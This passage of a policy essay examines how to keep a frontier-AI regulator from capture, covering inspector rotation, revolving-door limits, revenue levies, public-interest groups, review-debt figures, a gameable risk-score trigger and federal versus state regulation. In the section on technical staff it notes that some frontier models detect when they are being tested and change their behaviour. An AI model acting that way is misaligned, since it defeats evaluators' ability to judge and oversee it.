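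Protecting a regulator from capture can make it harder for the regulator to keep pace, and vice versa. Inspectors who work inside a company learn how its models behave, but they may also start to see problems as its managers do. Keeping inspectors at a distance makes them more independent but less informed. Wei and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with limits on staff moves between regulators and industry, which reduce conflicts of interest but can keep out people who understand frontier AI. Consulting more outside groups to guard against capture also slows policy down.

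### Rotation, waiting periods and pay

Rotation lets inspectors work closely with a company for a limited time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants but normally moves them after seven years at most. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved, but that explanation doesn't apply to Klaus Abbink's laboratory experiment in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), where bribes were smaller when the players acting as officials met a new partner every round.

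An AI regulator could move inspectors between developers about every two years, with a few months' overlap so that departing inspectors could brief their replacements. Inspectors who had seen several companies could also compare them, although developers would worry about their secrets.

Waiting periods stop officials from joining a company they regulated until some time has passed. The study of patent examiners, who were more generous to their future employers, suggests that officials do favor companies they may later join. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by deHaan and colleagues, mostly found the opposite among 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency had generally been tougher, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill.

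Waiting periods also have drawbacks. Law and Long found in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) that commissioners in American states with revolving-door laws had less expertise and served for less time. The drawbacks would probably be greater in AI, where much of what a person knows is out of date after a year away. It seems best to bar inspectors only from working for companies they have personally examined, for one year, and to pay them during that year.

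Higher pay alone does little to keep officials honest. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals and found that better-paid purchasing officers obtained lower prices, but only while the chance of an audit was moderate. After Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, officers on its highways demanded larger bribes from lorry drivers, according to Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015). An official's silence becomes more valuable to a company as the company grows, and no public salary could rise as fast, which is the problem Laffont and Tirole identified.

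Recruitment is the stronger reason to pay a regulator's staff more. Congress already lets the main federal financial regulators pay above the ordinary civil service scale, and it could do the same for an AI regulator.

### Secure funding and public records

A regulator that depends on a yearly vote in Congress can lose its budget after it offends a powerful company. A levy set at a fixed share of developers' revenue would avoid the vote and grow with the industry. At Anthropic's July 2026 revenue rate, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $65 million a year from that company, more than six times the budget of the US testing centre. The law would have to set the rate, so that no company could bargain over it or take its fees to a more lenient agency.

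Politicians can still restrict this kind of funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. A year later, the bureau's acting director declined to request a quarterly payment, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

Published records can make favouritism easier to see. In many proceedings, the US communications regulator requires people who lobby its decision-makers to file a public note of what they said. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would greatly limit companies' influence. The EU's meeting records support that view, since the records revealed how often officials met industry but did not change the balance.

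The evidence for publishing enforcement decisions is better. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases by the American workplace safety regulator about serious violations. One release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that supervisors record and review their decisions not to act. This would help with cases like Credit Suisse, because a regulator that never uses a power otherwise leaves little record to examine.

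### A formal role for public-interest groups

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation makes capture easier. Their answer, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party with three rights:

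1. It sees all the information the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

An official who wanted to ignore a violation would then have to hide it from the group or persuade the group to stay quiet. But the group could itself be captured, or could oppose reasonable compromises, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

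Two American studies suggest that giving a third party legal rights affects enforcement. Workers in the United States can request a safety inspection and accompany the inspector. David Weil found in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) that unionised workplaces were more likely to be inspected, received longer inspections and paid higher penalties. Many states fund an advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with an advocate allowed these companies lower profits. Neither study establishes that the public was better off overall.

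Full access would be harder to grant in AI, where a file might contain a working method of attack. A few people with security clearances could see such material on behalf of several groups. Deciding who speaks for the public would also be hard, since safety campaigners, civil rights groups and open-source developers want different things. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and let the groups challenge its order afterwards.

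### Technical staff and computing power

The remedies so far make officials more willing to act, but officials also need to understand what they regulate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and outsiders could check it if its maker disclosed how it works. Disclosure is not enough for frontier models, some of which detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost rated the strain on six existing arrangements for governing AI and found more where the systems were more capable. But he gave all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that the arrangements under more strain may simply have been designed less well.

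A regulator therefore needs staff who can invent new tests, and the chips to run them. Anthropic promised in June to supply the US government with some of both, but relying on Anthropic for them is a poor basis for supervising the company.

Hadfield sees her proposed registry of frontier models as a way to start building this expertise. Congress could create it before agreeing on any safety standard. In 2023 she and two colleagues suggested setting the registration threshold just above the largest models then available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that size, whether or not they were dangerous.

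### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope it set beforehand.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to check each one. After 360 days the developer has built six models and the team has finished checking three. The unfinished checks are part of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt", which also includes unresolved findings about models already in use. A long review does not by itself mean that anyone has lost control, since a second team could clear the backlog, and a short review may be a poor one.

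They therefore add a rule, published in advance, about what reviewers must finish before the developer takes its next major step. A company could distort the figures by starting the building clock late, or by defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hardest questions. An outside supervisor should time both the building and the review, and keep the raw logs. Until one exists, each developer would have to time itself. Publishing the figures would still be worthwhile, because it costs little and a regulator that saw the gap widening could hire more reviewers before a crisis.

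### An automatic trigger and how to game it

An agency can respond faster if it plans its response in advance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system modeled on banking rules for detecting risks that build up across the whole financial system. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a public coordinator, who would pass the reports to expert groups with prepared plans. If the same jailbreak worked on two companies' models, for example, the coordinator could warn the other companies.

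Mehta's system also tightens the controls on a model as its risk score rises. The score covers models that companies use internally, and it multiplies three numbers:

risk score = C × A × R

C is the amount of computing used in training, A is how independently the model acts, and R is how many people and systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous model in the industry for A and the most widely connected for R. The regulator uses the high end of its estimates, so a company that discloses less gets a higher score.

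Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, is used by about 400 researchers inside one company, and writes code that goes into other products. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The first two rows of the table are Mehta's, and the others show how the score could fall with little or no reduction in danger.

| Situation | Calculation | Score | Strictest tier? |
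|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| High estimates, which the rule uses | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Staff approve the model's code with one click, so the company claims less reach | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| A better method gives an equally capable model with less training | 9 × 10²⁵ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
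| A rival's model becomes twice as autonomous | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.425 × 0.25 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

The one-click approval is the easiest trick, because the same code still reaches the same products. An adjustment for training efficiency could account for the better method, if outsiders could measure that efficiency. The last row is a flaw in the design, since it occurs without anyone cheating. When the leading model becomes more autonomous, every other model's score falls, so the rule becomes looser for them just as the industry speeds up. Fixed scales for A and R would prevent this.

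The system has two other measures, one for testing and one for how reliably the model behaves safely under pressure. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the invented model misbehave, but this counts as only 588 hours because most of them work for the company, and an hour by a company tester counts as 0.3. The strictest tier requires 1,000 hours. The company could make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours of its own testing, less than a month's work for ten people, even if they found nothing new. Mehta suggests discounting repeated tests.

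Mehta expects companies to game the score and recommends standard tables for setting A and R, outside audits, and penalties for false figures. Banks have used their own models to make their assets look safer, so international rules now count a bank's risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure. If AI regulators copied that percentage, a company could still lower a standard score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the strictest tier, so the standard score should decide the tier.

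Since 1991, automatic rules have required American bank regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that these rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the financial crisis, partly because capital falls only after a bank is in trouble. Under Mehta's proposal, a dangerous result in a capability test would tighten controls immediately, even if the other measures had not changed. He acknowledges that regulators have no accounts they can use to verify a model's capability, and that test scores could give false assurance.

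Mehta proposes an industry-wide index of how fast AI capabilities are growing. Regulators would have to respond publicly but could decide what to do. This is probably the best use of such figures, because regulators wouldn't have to act on a misleading number but would have to explain any decision not to act.

### One national regulator or several

Mehta warns that a government might use a coordinator with this much information to coerce developers or punish those it disliked. Several regulators would be harder for a company or a president to control than one, but the Trump administration has tried to reduce their number.

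The White House's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. It also directed the communications regulator to consider a national reporting standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI models' output. White House advisers were to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety or states' own use of AI.

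The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. By late June the department was the only agency to have met its deadline, according to WLF (2026), the blog of a pro-business legal foundation. Its main success came in Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block the law in April, and the department joined the case two weeks later.

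The foundation's blog calls the result a win for the task force, but no judge had ruled on whether the law was valid. Enforcement stopped after xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which relies mainly on disclosure and consumers' rights and takes effect in January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry (*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). The governor had also supported a national ban on state AI laws, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

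The other results are modest. In July the FTC (2026) proposed a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state rules. It used Colorado's law as its example, although Stateline noted that the state had already repealed the provision. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November the department announced a separate task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

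The order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law in July. Congress could override state laws much more effectively, but the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state rules on model development, but only for three years, and would have left states free to regulate how models are used. The three main proposals before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

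Supporters of a single regulator are right that overlap costs money. A developer may have to report the same incident to New York and California on different deadlines. The states' frontier laws mostly spare start-ups, but a law like Colorado's original one could affect any business that used AI to choose employees or borrowers. It would also be impossible for all fifty states to hire people able to test a frontier model.

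Several regulators are harder to capture than one because a company has to persuade all of them. California's legislature dropped yearly audits, but Illinois adopted them. Eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day in October (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*), so a favour from one attorney general would not have ended the litigation.

Banking provides good evidence of both the drawbacks and the benefits of having two regulators. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Banks therefore faced inconsistent standards, but the second examiner also caught problems that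 the first had tolerated. The economists attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy and partly to thinner resources, and found no sign that examiners were seeking jobs at the banks.

The best arrangement for AI is probably one well-funded national testing centre, a common form for reporting incidents, and states that can still sue developers and set stricter duties. The states would need direct access to the centre's results, because one regulator can obstruct another. Before Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the federal deposit insurer had doubts about the bank, but the Office of Thrift Supervision resisted letting the insurer's staff examine the bank's loan files.
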